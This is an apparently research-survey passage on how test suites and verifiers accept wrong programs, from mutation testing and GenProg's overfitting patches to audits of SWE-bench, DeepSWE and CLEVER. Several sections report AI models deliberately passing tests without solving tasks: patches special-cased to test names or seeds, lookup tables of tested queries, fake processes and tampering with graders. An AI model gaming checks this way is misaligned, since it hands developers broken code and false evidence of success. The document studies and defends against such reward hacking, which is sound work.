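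A more modest aim is to rule out only those wrong programs that are similar to the one under test. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that a program P is either correct or "close" to a correct one. The tester looks for a suite that P passes and that includes, for every program close to P that computes a different function, at least one test on which its output differs from P's. Under this assumption, P must then be correct. If P were wrong, a correct program close to it would give a different output on at least one test, and P would have failed that test.

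Even this suite may be impossible to find automatically. Budd and colleagues point out that a method for generating it would also let us decide whether P computes the same function as any given program in Φ, by running both on the suite and checking whether they agree. For most interesting classes of programs, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

They did find small classes in which a few tests are enough. One class consists of Lisp programs that can only take lists apart and join the pieces. If all the elements of the input are different, the output shows where each piece came from, so a single test distinguishes a well-formed program in this class from every other that computes something different. Nobody can write a lookup table in this class because its programs contain no conditional branches, and a lookup table needs one to compare its input with the stored inputs.

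Decision tables, which specify actions for combinations of yes-or-no conditions, allow branches. With n conditions there can be 2^n inputs, but Budd and colleagues prove that about two tests per table entry are enough under certain assumptions. One is that no two rules prescribe exactly the same actions. They show why this assumption matters with two tables of four conditions each. Eight tests rule out every small change to the first table. The second table agrees with the first on all eight tests but treats another input differently.

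These results hold because the tester knows in advance that the program belongs to a restricted class, but Python programs written by a language model are not restricted in this way.

### Inference adequacy

In 1983, Elaine Weyuker proposed judging a test suite by the program one could infer from it. An inference procedure receives only the tested inputs and their outputs, and constructs a program that fits them. Under her definition, the suite is adequate only if the inferred program computes the same function as both the program under test and the specification.

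Suppose the specification is to double a number, and the suite has the tests 0 → 0 and 2 → 4. Both x + x and x · x pass these tests. The inference procedure might infer squaring, so the suite isn't adequate, even though a correct doubling program passes it. Adding 3 → 6 rules out squaring. A procedure that selects short formulas would then infer doubling, but one that memorizes the tests would still return a table with three entries. Whether a suite is adequate therefore depends on the inference procedure as well as the tests. The definition also requires checking whether programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general, and Weyuker went on to consider approximations to the definition.

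A test suite that serves as a training reward has to satisfy something close to Weyuker's condition. Training or search aims to produce a program that passes the suite, and the resulting program is in effect inferred from the suite. It is also the program under test, so the requirement that the inferred program match the program under test holds automatically. The condition also requires the inferred program to match the specification, which is what the developer wants from training.

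The comparison isn't exact. A model usually also reads a description of the task, and its earlier training on human-written code makes some programs much more likely than others, so the suite doesn't have to convey the whole specification. But a model can write many different programs for the same task, whereas the inference procedure returns only one. The suite is therefore adequate only if every passing program that the model is at all likely to write matches the specification. This means that q, the probability that the model writes a wrong program that passes, has to be close to zero. Since q depends on the model, a suite that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for another that is better at finding unusual programs.

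### The competent programmer hypothesis

Testers have long found inadequate suites useful because they assume that the programs they test are nearly right. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward made this assumption, which became known as the competent programmer hypothesis, explicit in 1978 when they wrote that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) quote this sentence in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* and add that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward offered no proof. Budd and colleagues rely on the hypothesis in their proof when they assume that P or some program in Φ is correct. They call a program that violates the hypothesis "pathological".

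The hypothesis underlies mutation testing, which measures the quality of a test suite. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and measures what share of the changed programs fail at least one test. If programmers' real errors are also small changes, this share should indicate how well the suite detects them. Mutation testing also assumes that tests able to detect small changes will mostly detect larger errors composed of them, which is called the coupling effect. Stein and colleagues report that several rigorous studies support this assumption.

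The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed, even for human programmers. Stein and colleagues review two early studies, one of which classed about 20% of bugs as simple and the other about 85%. A later study of more than 4,000 open-source projects found that most real bugs differed significantly from the corrected code. Stein and colleagues question this result because about 40% of the issues that developers label as bugs are requests for other changes. In their own study, they took 397 bugs from five Java projects and tried to turn the corrected code back into the faulty code by applying a series of standard mutations. They concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true, but that common mutations can't reliably reproduce real bugs, mainly because these mutations don't add method calls or blocks of code.

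A search that selects programs for passing the tests need not produce nearly correct programs. Suppose a suite detects 95% of the wrong programs that people typically write. If a developer writes one wrong program, there is a 5% chance that it passes. If a search generates 100 wrong programs of the same kind and keeps those that pass, it will keep five on average. The suite detects none of the wrong programs that the search keeps, even though their errors are ordinary human ones. Reinforcement learning can also shift a model toward programs that people writing in good faith would rarely write, such as lookup tables. A detection rate measured on human mistakes may not apply to those programs.

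Language models learn to code largely from programs written by people, so their first attempts may well resemble what people write. The hypothesis arguably held, at least loosely, for the real compiler that Codex wrote first, but not for the lookup table that the search selected.

### Evidence from automated program repair

Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem before language models could write useful code. A generate-and-validate repair tool starts with a faulty program and a test suite that exposes the fault. It tries many edits, called patches, and accepts one if the patched program passes the whole suite. GenProg, a well-known tool of this kind, creates patches by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. It decides which patches to develop further using the number of tests passed, a score with no learned component.

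GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. It calls a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the correct output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it eliminates the defect.

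| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects in the evaluation | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's patches gave wrong outputs even on the tested inputs. The tool accepted them because some test scripts didn't check the output. For libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally signals success. For PHP, the patched interpreter also ran the script that tested it, and a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a pass.

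Limited coverage accounts for the remaining errors. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 (95%) were wrong. For each wrong patch, Qi and colleagues had a test case that exposed the error, so this figure doesn't depend only on their reading of the code.

The wrong patches also differed from typical human mistakes. In 104 of the 110 cases, the plausible patch had the same effect as deleting some of the program's functionality. Often one test exercised a defect in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made that test pass and left the other results unchanged. In libtiff, the tools removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that had allowed remote attackers to run their own code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many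 as any other tool.

Stronger tests eliminated the wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the known wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. In the notation used earlier, the new tests reduced q but left p, the probability of a correct program, near zero. One likely reason is that GenProg couldn't make the edits that correct patches required. Another is that the original program usually failed only one test, so the score gave the search almost no guidance.

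These numbers come from a single benchmark, and 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality. Qi and colleagues also expect deletion to be less effective where the tests cover the affected feature better. Their explanation matches the competent programmer hypothesis. Weak suites may suit human developers, who understand the application more broadly and want to write correct patches, but not a tool that has only the tests to guide it.

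In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured the same effect with a second test suite. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's specification. The tool KLEE generated the other from the instructor's solution, and the researchers added tests by hand where KLEE missed a branch. The repair tools used one suite to find patches, and the researchers held out the other to evaluate them, as Zhao and colleagues did with their hidden tests.

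With the instructor's suite, GenProg found a passing patch for 466 of 778 faulty programs, and the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name TrpAutoRepair, had the same median. Patches were worse when the tools had only part of the suite. If a program already passed most of the tests, a patch was more likely to make it worse on the held-out tests than to improve it. When the tools used the generated tests instead and the instructor's tests were held out, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests.

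One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program passed five of the six generated tests but failed on (2, 0, 1), for which the answer is 1. GenProg, which used these tests to guide its search, patched the program to return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. This gives the right answer for (2, 0, 1), and no other generated test has a second number smaller than its first, so the patched program passed all six. But it returns 8 instead of 6 for (6, 2, 8), and its score on the instructor's suite fell from six out of seven to five. With a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that also passed all six generated tests but returns the third number only after the program has ruled out the other two, which works for any three numbers.

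GenProg trims unnecessary edits from its patches, on the theory that a smaller change is less likely to contain special cases for the tests, but trimming did not reduce overfitting. Le, Thung and colleagues found that overfitting also affects tools that synthesize patches by analyzing a program's meaning instead of searching randomly.

The contrast between people and search tools is less clear in the study by Smith and colleagues. The students had also revised their programs using the instructor's suite, but they could see only how many tests passed, and their grade was proportional to that number. Their final programs often failed held-out tests too, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in quality between the students' fixes and the tools' patches. The students were beginners, so inexperience may explain many of their errors. But having only a pass count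 to judge their revisions by may also have made their programs less reliable on untested inputs than the competent programmer hypothesis would suggest.

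## How often coding benchmarks accept wrong programs, and how well repairs work

Coding agents now face much the same check as the repair tools that Qi and colleagues studied. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for these agents, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that a developer has since resolved. The agent is given the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other set consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that unrelated features still work. The agent sees neither set, and its patch must pass every test. The developer's own fix, called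 the gold patch, passes them all.

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The tests still come from the same set of changes as the gold patch. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests confirm one particular fix and were never meant to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones.

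### How an audit establishes a false accept

An auditor can show that a test suite has accepted a wrong program by running that program and the reference solution on further inputs and comparing the results. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with fewer than ten tests per problem on average. Their tool, EvalPlus, expanded the tests 80-fold, and pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

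In a large project, it is harder to tell whether a program that behaves differently from the reference is wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compared passing patches from three agents with the reference patches and found that 29.6% behaved differently on some input. They examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behavior in question. In one case, the only fix requested in the issue was to stop the plotting library Matplotlib from crashing when a user saved a figure object to a file. The agent's patch left the reloaded figure without its drawing canvas, while the reference patch kept the canvas accessible.

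*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both the task description and the gold patch to produce auditing tests. A model that works from the description alone may write down a wrong expected output, and one that works from the gold patch alone may test choices that the description leaves open. TestJack writes tests from the description, keeps those that the gold patch passes, and uses a second model to check whether the description requires the tested behavior. It refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose developers wrote their own tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

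These figures estimate the share of accepted answers that are wrong, called w in the earlier derivation. They come from patches that models wrote while trying to solve the task. A training run also searches for whatever passes, so it matters whether a model looking for a wrong patch that passes could find one.

### Attacks on SWE-bench Verified

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often incorrect patches pass the tests on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a fix has to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labeled as the fix it must not submit. It could propose up to three patches per task, each meant to pass without solving the issue. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks.

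Rajan then checked whether the passing patches differed from the gold patch. Comparing their text showed that some were copies. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that call the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked which inputs the issue states. Each script ran twice on the gold patch, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on each candidate. On three of the 14 tasks, only the gold fix had passed. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy made the requested change only while one of two named tests was running.

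Rajan repeated the attack with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, both with and without the excerpt from the gold patch. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behavior | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the gold excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

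The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, which are the same in every row. The last row is the closest to training, where a model doesn't see the gold patch, although training allows far more than three attempts per task. Without the excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches matched the gold patch by accident, compared with 6 of 141 when it knew what to avoid. It may have remembered the real fixes from its training data, or they may have been the shortest patches that pass.

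The right-hand column is stricter because a patch can differ from the gold patch without being wrong. In one Django task, the issue concerns an empty list of fields. The gold patch handles every kind of empty collection, but the attacker's patch handles only the empty list. Rajan labeled this patch borderline. The stricter count also misses some clear hacks. Another patch special-cased a property named "bar", the name the test uses, but differed from the gold patch only on inputs that the issue doesn't state. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches labeled at least one as a hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), a rate between the two automatic ones.

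Weak tests could also inflate scores on public leaderboards. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arises because a task must be passable to be hackable. Among tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass in some way, the hackable ones still had modestly higher pass rates when Rajan pooled three runs (p = 0.014).

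The sample is small and comes from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The same family of models wrote the attacks and the scripts that checked them, and nobody read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5. The scripts can also miss differences, so an attacker may have hacked more tasks than Rajan counted.

### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan applied the same check to patches already used as training data. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent working on a task) used to train the open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers kept a trajectory only if its final patch passed the task's tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

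Rajan set aside patches identical to the gold fix and obtained results for 873 others, one per task. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold fix on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes. Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. It called 18 unclear and 91 harmless, for instance because they returned the same items in another order. Sonnet 5.5, which didn't see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong. The share judged wrong is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough, though no person labeled any of these cases.

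Some of the wrong patches look like deliberate exploits. One checked for the random seeds the tests use and returned answers from a table. Others could be honest mistakes, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of the 589 available lexers (components that split source code into tokens). Training reinforces both kinds, but Rajan makes no claim about what the model learned from them. Zhang's experiment with leaky tests addresses that question.

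Two other public training sets had lower rates. Rajan's reviewers judged 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) wrong in R2E-Gym and 9 of 384 (2.3%) in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. In two of those nine, the tests covered only unrelated work that the developer had bundled with the fix, so a patch that ignored the issue got full reward.

### DeepSWE and the science graders

Sonnet 5.5 tried to hack each of 112 DeepSWE tasks twice, once seeing only what the agent normally sees and once with access to the tests. Rajan counted a hack only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Nine tasks (8.0%) had such a hack. In one, a program that should encode and decode an index kept the index in memory instead, so decoding worked only in the process that had done the encoding.

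Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to DeepSWE's leaderboard, and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Yao and colleagues report 43.5% for the same benchmark. However, 542 of Rajan's patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screened these differences and agreed that 47 were errors. A stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12, dismissed 20 and left 15 undecided. Neither study had people judge which differences were errors. The studies used different models and attempts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that they disagree more about which differences count as errors than about how often patches differ from the reference.

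Graders of scientific results were harder to exploit. In Terminal-Bench-Science, agents produce outputs such as fitted parameters, reconstructed maps and proofs. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 61 of the benchmark's tasks for up to an hour each, with instructions to work out how the grader operates and try at least three kinds of attack. None of these attacks succeeded, although a simpler attack with access to the tests had succeeded on one of 67 tasks.

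Rajan then tested the graders without an attacker, by scaling the reference outputs, adding noise to them, shuffling their rows or replacing values with "not a number". Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output, and five accepted at least one. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables in which every location was missing. Another accepted a map with all its values multiplied by 1.34, and fixing that grader requires deciding how far a legitimate method may underestimate. The attacks had failed on all five of these tasks, so a failed attack doesn't show that a grader is strict enough.

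### Correct programs that tests reject

OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct programs. OpenAI selected 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one implementation. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. In one of these tasks, the original developer had fixed three problems in a mathematics function at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

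OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, where false rejects should be most common, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Audits for false accepts start from patches that passed, so their rates can't be subtracted from this one to find the net error in a score.

False rejects can also favor models that have memorized the gold patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

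OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Low test coverage was the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated pipeline flagged 4.1% for the same problem. The other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that were misleading or omitted something the tests required.

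*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. When they changed a description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests, which guards against false rejects. The engineers didn't write new tests, but they discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and added a single assertion to one other.

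Rajan tried to hack 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and succeeded on 23. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but only contained a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. On a further 35 tasks, patches passed the tests, but it was unclear even after checking whether they were correct. The repair made the task descriptions fairer to correct programs but did much less to exclude incorrect ones.

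Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. Yu and colleagues generated stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones (19.8%). According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation, found 53 with new tests tied to particular behavior of the gold patch, and revised or removed those tests.

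It can be hard to tell whether a patch misses a requirement or only differs from the gold patch in an incidental detail. In one Django task, the gold patch converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests use only text passwords, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. These patches fail a stricter test that uses other types of password. Yu and colleagues call them wrong because the receiving function accepts only text. But the issue, as they summarize it, is only a request for a new way of passing the password, so the stricter test could also be enforcing a choice made in the gold patch.

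To limit false rejects, Yu and colleagues had a model write variants of each gold patch and had three models vote on whether each variant was equivalent to the gold patch. They loosened any test that rejected an equivalent variant, and when an incorrect variant passed every test, they added a test that rejected it.

### Checking a repair by execution

The basic procedure for repairing a test suite after a false accept has three steps:

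- Write a test that should expose the wrong patch.
- Run it on the gold patch, which must pass.
- Run it on the wrong patch, which must fail.

The second step alone removes most tests that models write. In Rajan's experiment, Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. One of the faulty tests expected Django's `escape` function to decode HTML symbols, but the function is meant to encode them. If a developer added such a test to a training reward, every correct patch would receive zero reward, and only wrong patches could receive any.

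One can ask a language model whether a test blocks the wrong patch instead of running the test. Rajan's judge said that a test blocked the wrong patch 92 times across four versions of the procedure, and execution could settle 61 of these verdicts. Only 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 both the gold patch and the wrong patch passed. In the version without the second step, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few to compare versions of the procedure, but the results do show that the judge's verdicts were unreliable.

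Rajan's own software also had a fault that hid errors. If a patch didn't fit the code, a script applied the parts that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. The results above come from a corrected version that stops with an error if any part of a patch doesn't fit.

Repairs worked much better once Rajan required running each new test on both the gold fix and the wrong patch. Of the 324 wrong patches that Rajan eventually confirmed in the SWE-smith data, 290 now have a test that the gold fix passes and the wrong patch fails. All 23 hacked tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 also have such a test.

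A test suite that fails on the original faulty code and passes on the gold patch may still misjudge other patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that checks generated test suites against many patches for the same task. The best suites met both conditions in 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labeled correct and rejected every one labeled incorrect in only 9.21% of tasks. The labels came from the tasks' official tests, so some of the disagreement may reflect errors in those tests.

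### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Developers can also look for false accepts before they train a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray generates model answers with a known correct verdict and alters them in ways that might confuse a verifier, such as adding a contradictory final answer. A lenient verifier and a stricter one then check each answer. If only the lenient one accepts an answer, it is probably a false accept, and the developer can inspect it.

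Ray deliberately built faulty verifiers for three kinds of task. The verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. These rates don't measure how common such faults are, but the experiment does show which repairs help. The worst mathematics verifier accepted any response whose first number was right. Requiring a marked final answer reduced its false accepts from 100 of 120 to 28, and stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest.

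A simple search over a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit in the faulty mathematics verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. Ray also ran a small policy-gradient learner that chose among templates. Its average reward reached 0.97, but the stricter verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. Ray didn't train a language model, whose answers would vary far more than a pool of templates.

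A verifier can also have a low false-accept rate because it rejects nearly everything. Ray tested `jsonschema`, an existing tool for checking structured data, on 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none because it couldn't parse any of them, so the test didn't show whether it can recognize wrong content. Ray also compared two mathematics verifiers. `math-verify` accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it in the required form. A stricter verifier accepted none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but the stricter one could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for `math-verify`, so it could reject some correct answers in a more varied set.

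### Loops of attack and repair

Fuzzing with templates finds the kinds of error its designer anticipated. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find others. A "hacker" model tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block the exploit. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. Repetition matters because a task can have several weaknesses. One task required a virtual display with three resolutions, and agents passed it by installing fake packages, starting a fake process, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

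On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues saved time by leaving out the solver and checking each repair only against the reference solution. The final verifier blocked every attack in their evaluation, but it also rejected every honest solution. One of the defenses disabled the standard way of loading custom code, which the task instructions recommend but the reference solution doesn't use. After the researchers had a model relax the defenses that were too strict, the verifier accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and still blocked the attacks.

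Repairs were tested on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with a model as the solver. They cut the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39% to 17%, but the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a comparison with reference values. This stopped agents from faking success, but it also rejected solutions that legitimately changed the statistical model's objective.

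Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, reduced this problem. They copied only the agent's expected output files into a separate environment for grading, so the agent couldn't tamper with the grading software. Each repair had to pass a review, and the repaired verifier had to accept a collection of known honest solutions and let a solver succeed in a fresh attempt. A model weaker than Claude Opus 5 made the repairs. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, they reduced the success rate of Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its success rate on honest attempts fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, its attacks succeeded 99.3% of the time before the repairs and 63.1% after. A model in training normally can't read that code, but it can learn about the verifier from many rewarded attempts.

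Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues describe one that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The verifier has no access to the underlying storage, so secure deletion and ordinary deletion look the same from inside the test environment.

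## Exact checks that leave out properties of the intended behavior

The verifier for the secure-deletion task would accept ordinary deletion no matter how many files it tested. Adding tests helps when a check has missed some inputs, but if the check leaves out a property that users want, a program without that property can pass on every possible input.

### What a check for sorting has to cover

Suppose a program could check the output of a sorting function on every list of integers. The table adds one requirement at a time and gives a wrong function that still passes.

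| The output must | A wrong function that passes on every input |
|---|---|
| Be in ascending order | Returns the empty list |
| Also be as long as the input | Returns zeros, as many as the input has elements |
| Also contain the same values as the input, however often | Removes duplicates, sorts, and pads with copies of the smallest value, so that [1, 2, 2] becomes [1, 1, 2] |
| Also contain each value as often as the input does | None |

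The last requirement makes the output a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input. For integers, this leaves only one correct output, because any collection of integers has only one ascending arrangement.

The requirements in the table don't limit how long the function can take. A function that tries one arrangement after another until it finds an ascending one meets all of them. A list of 20 different integers has about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so at a billion per second the function could take about 77 years. The requirements also allow the function to overwrite the original list, which another part of the program may still use.

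Sorting records instead of integers introduces further gaps. Suppose a list contains Ana with a score of 2, Ben with 1 and Cleo with 2, in that order, and a function must sort it by score. If the check compares only the scores, the function can attach them to the wrong names and still pass. A check that compares whole records still accepts either the order Ben, Ana, Cleo or the order Ben, Cleo, Ana. A sorting function is stable if it keeps records with equal keys in their original order, which here means Ana before Cleo. Stability matters to someone who has already sorted the list by name and wants to keep that order within each score. Other users may not care, so the word "sort" alone doesn't determine whether a check should require stability. A program can check stability exactly, but someone has to decide to include that requirement.

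### What formal specifications leave out

A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do, but it often omits some of the intended behavior. According to Barr and colleagues, the models that testers use as oracles usually capture only a system's salient properties, enough to generate tests or check results. Many specify a precondition that must hold before an operation and a postcondition that the operation must achieve. Others specify an invariant that must hold throughout. Violating an invariant reveals an error, but a program can satisfy the invariant and still be wrong, so Barr and colleagues class invariants as partial oracles. Assertions are narrower still, since each checks a limited set of properties at one point in the program.

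One example is a rule for a stack, a list to which a program adds and removes items at the same end. The rule requires that adding an item and then removing one give back the original stack, unless the stack was already full. A faulty stack that stores 0 in place of every item satisfies this rule on all inputs, because the rule doesn't restrict which item the stack stores. A second rule, about reading the top item, would expose the fault.

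Barr and colleagues attribute part of the problem to abstraction. A model has to simplify, so it may omit behavior that matters or allow behavior that the real system can't produce. Simplification also causes false rejects. Tests against models of embedded systems, where timing is critical, often fail when the program differs from the model only in harmless ways.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

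In Tan's experiment, a verifier correctly proved that a program that always returned 0 met its contract. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems, provides evidence on how often specifications are wrong. It uses Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. A model reads an English description, writes a formal specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. The model then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark as avoiding specifications that "allow vacuous solutions".

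In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the CLEVER benchmark with three AI agents and judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed each finding and accepted them all. In 48 of the 80, the specification's author made a mistake in expressing the requirement in Lean, and in another 21 the author misread the English description. The most common Lean mistake, found in 15 problems, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, suppose a function should return the largest element of a list if the list isn't empty. With this mistake, the specification requires that the list isn't empty and that the result is its largest element, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

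The 80 therefore include specifications that require too much and others that require too little. Sosso and colleagues found that the references tended to be too permissive, for instance by not specifying behavior on invalid inputs. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2026), who tested the specifications on generated examples and flagged 18, 16 of them because the postcondition required too little. That is about 10% of the benchmark.

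Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. On most of the others, the agents proved that a program satisfied the flawed specification. Claude Opus 4.6 did this 34 times, GPT-5.4 33 times and Kimi K2.5 24 times. It happened more often when the error made the specification weaker. These programs may still be correct, because a correct program can satisfy a weak specification, but the proofs don't show that they are.

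Comparing two independently written specifications revealed more errors, although CLEVER's comparison has a gap of its own. Write P(f, x) if program f meets the model's specification on input x, and Q(f, x) if it meets the reference. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every f,

(P(f, x) for all x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for all x).

If no program can satisfy either of two specifications on every input, it is trivially true that any program satisfies one exactly when it satisfies the other, so the two count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each of them. Comparison with a reference can also reject good specifications. In 13 further problems, the English description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from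 the reference, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference.

The benchmark *VERINA* (2025) also covers the full process in Lean, but it tests whether a specification accepts known correct outputs and rejects known incorrect ones. For sorting, the incorrect output [0, 0, 0] for the input [3, 1, 2] would expose a specification that doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input. *VERINA* first tries to prove how the specification relates to a reference, but Sosso and colleagues report that the prover rarely settles the question. When it doesn't, the benchmark uses a finite set of tests to judge a specification that covers all inputs.

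A proof checker such as Lean's takes a formal statement and a proof, and verifies that each step of the proof follows from the rules. It doesn't receive the original question in English, so it guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, whether that statement is a mathematical theorem or a claim about a program.

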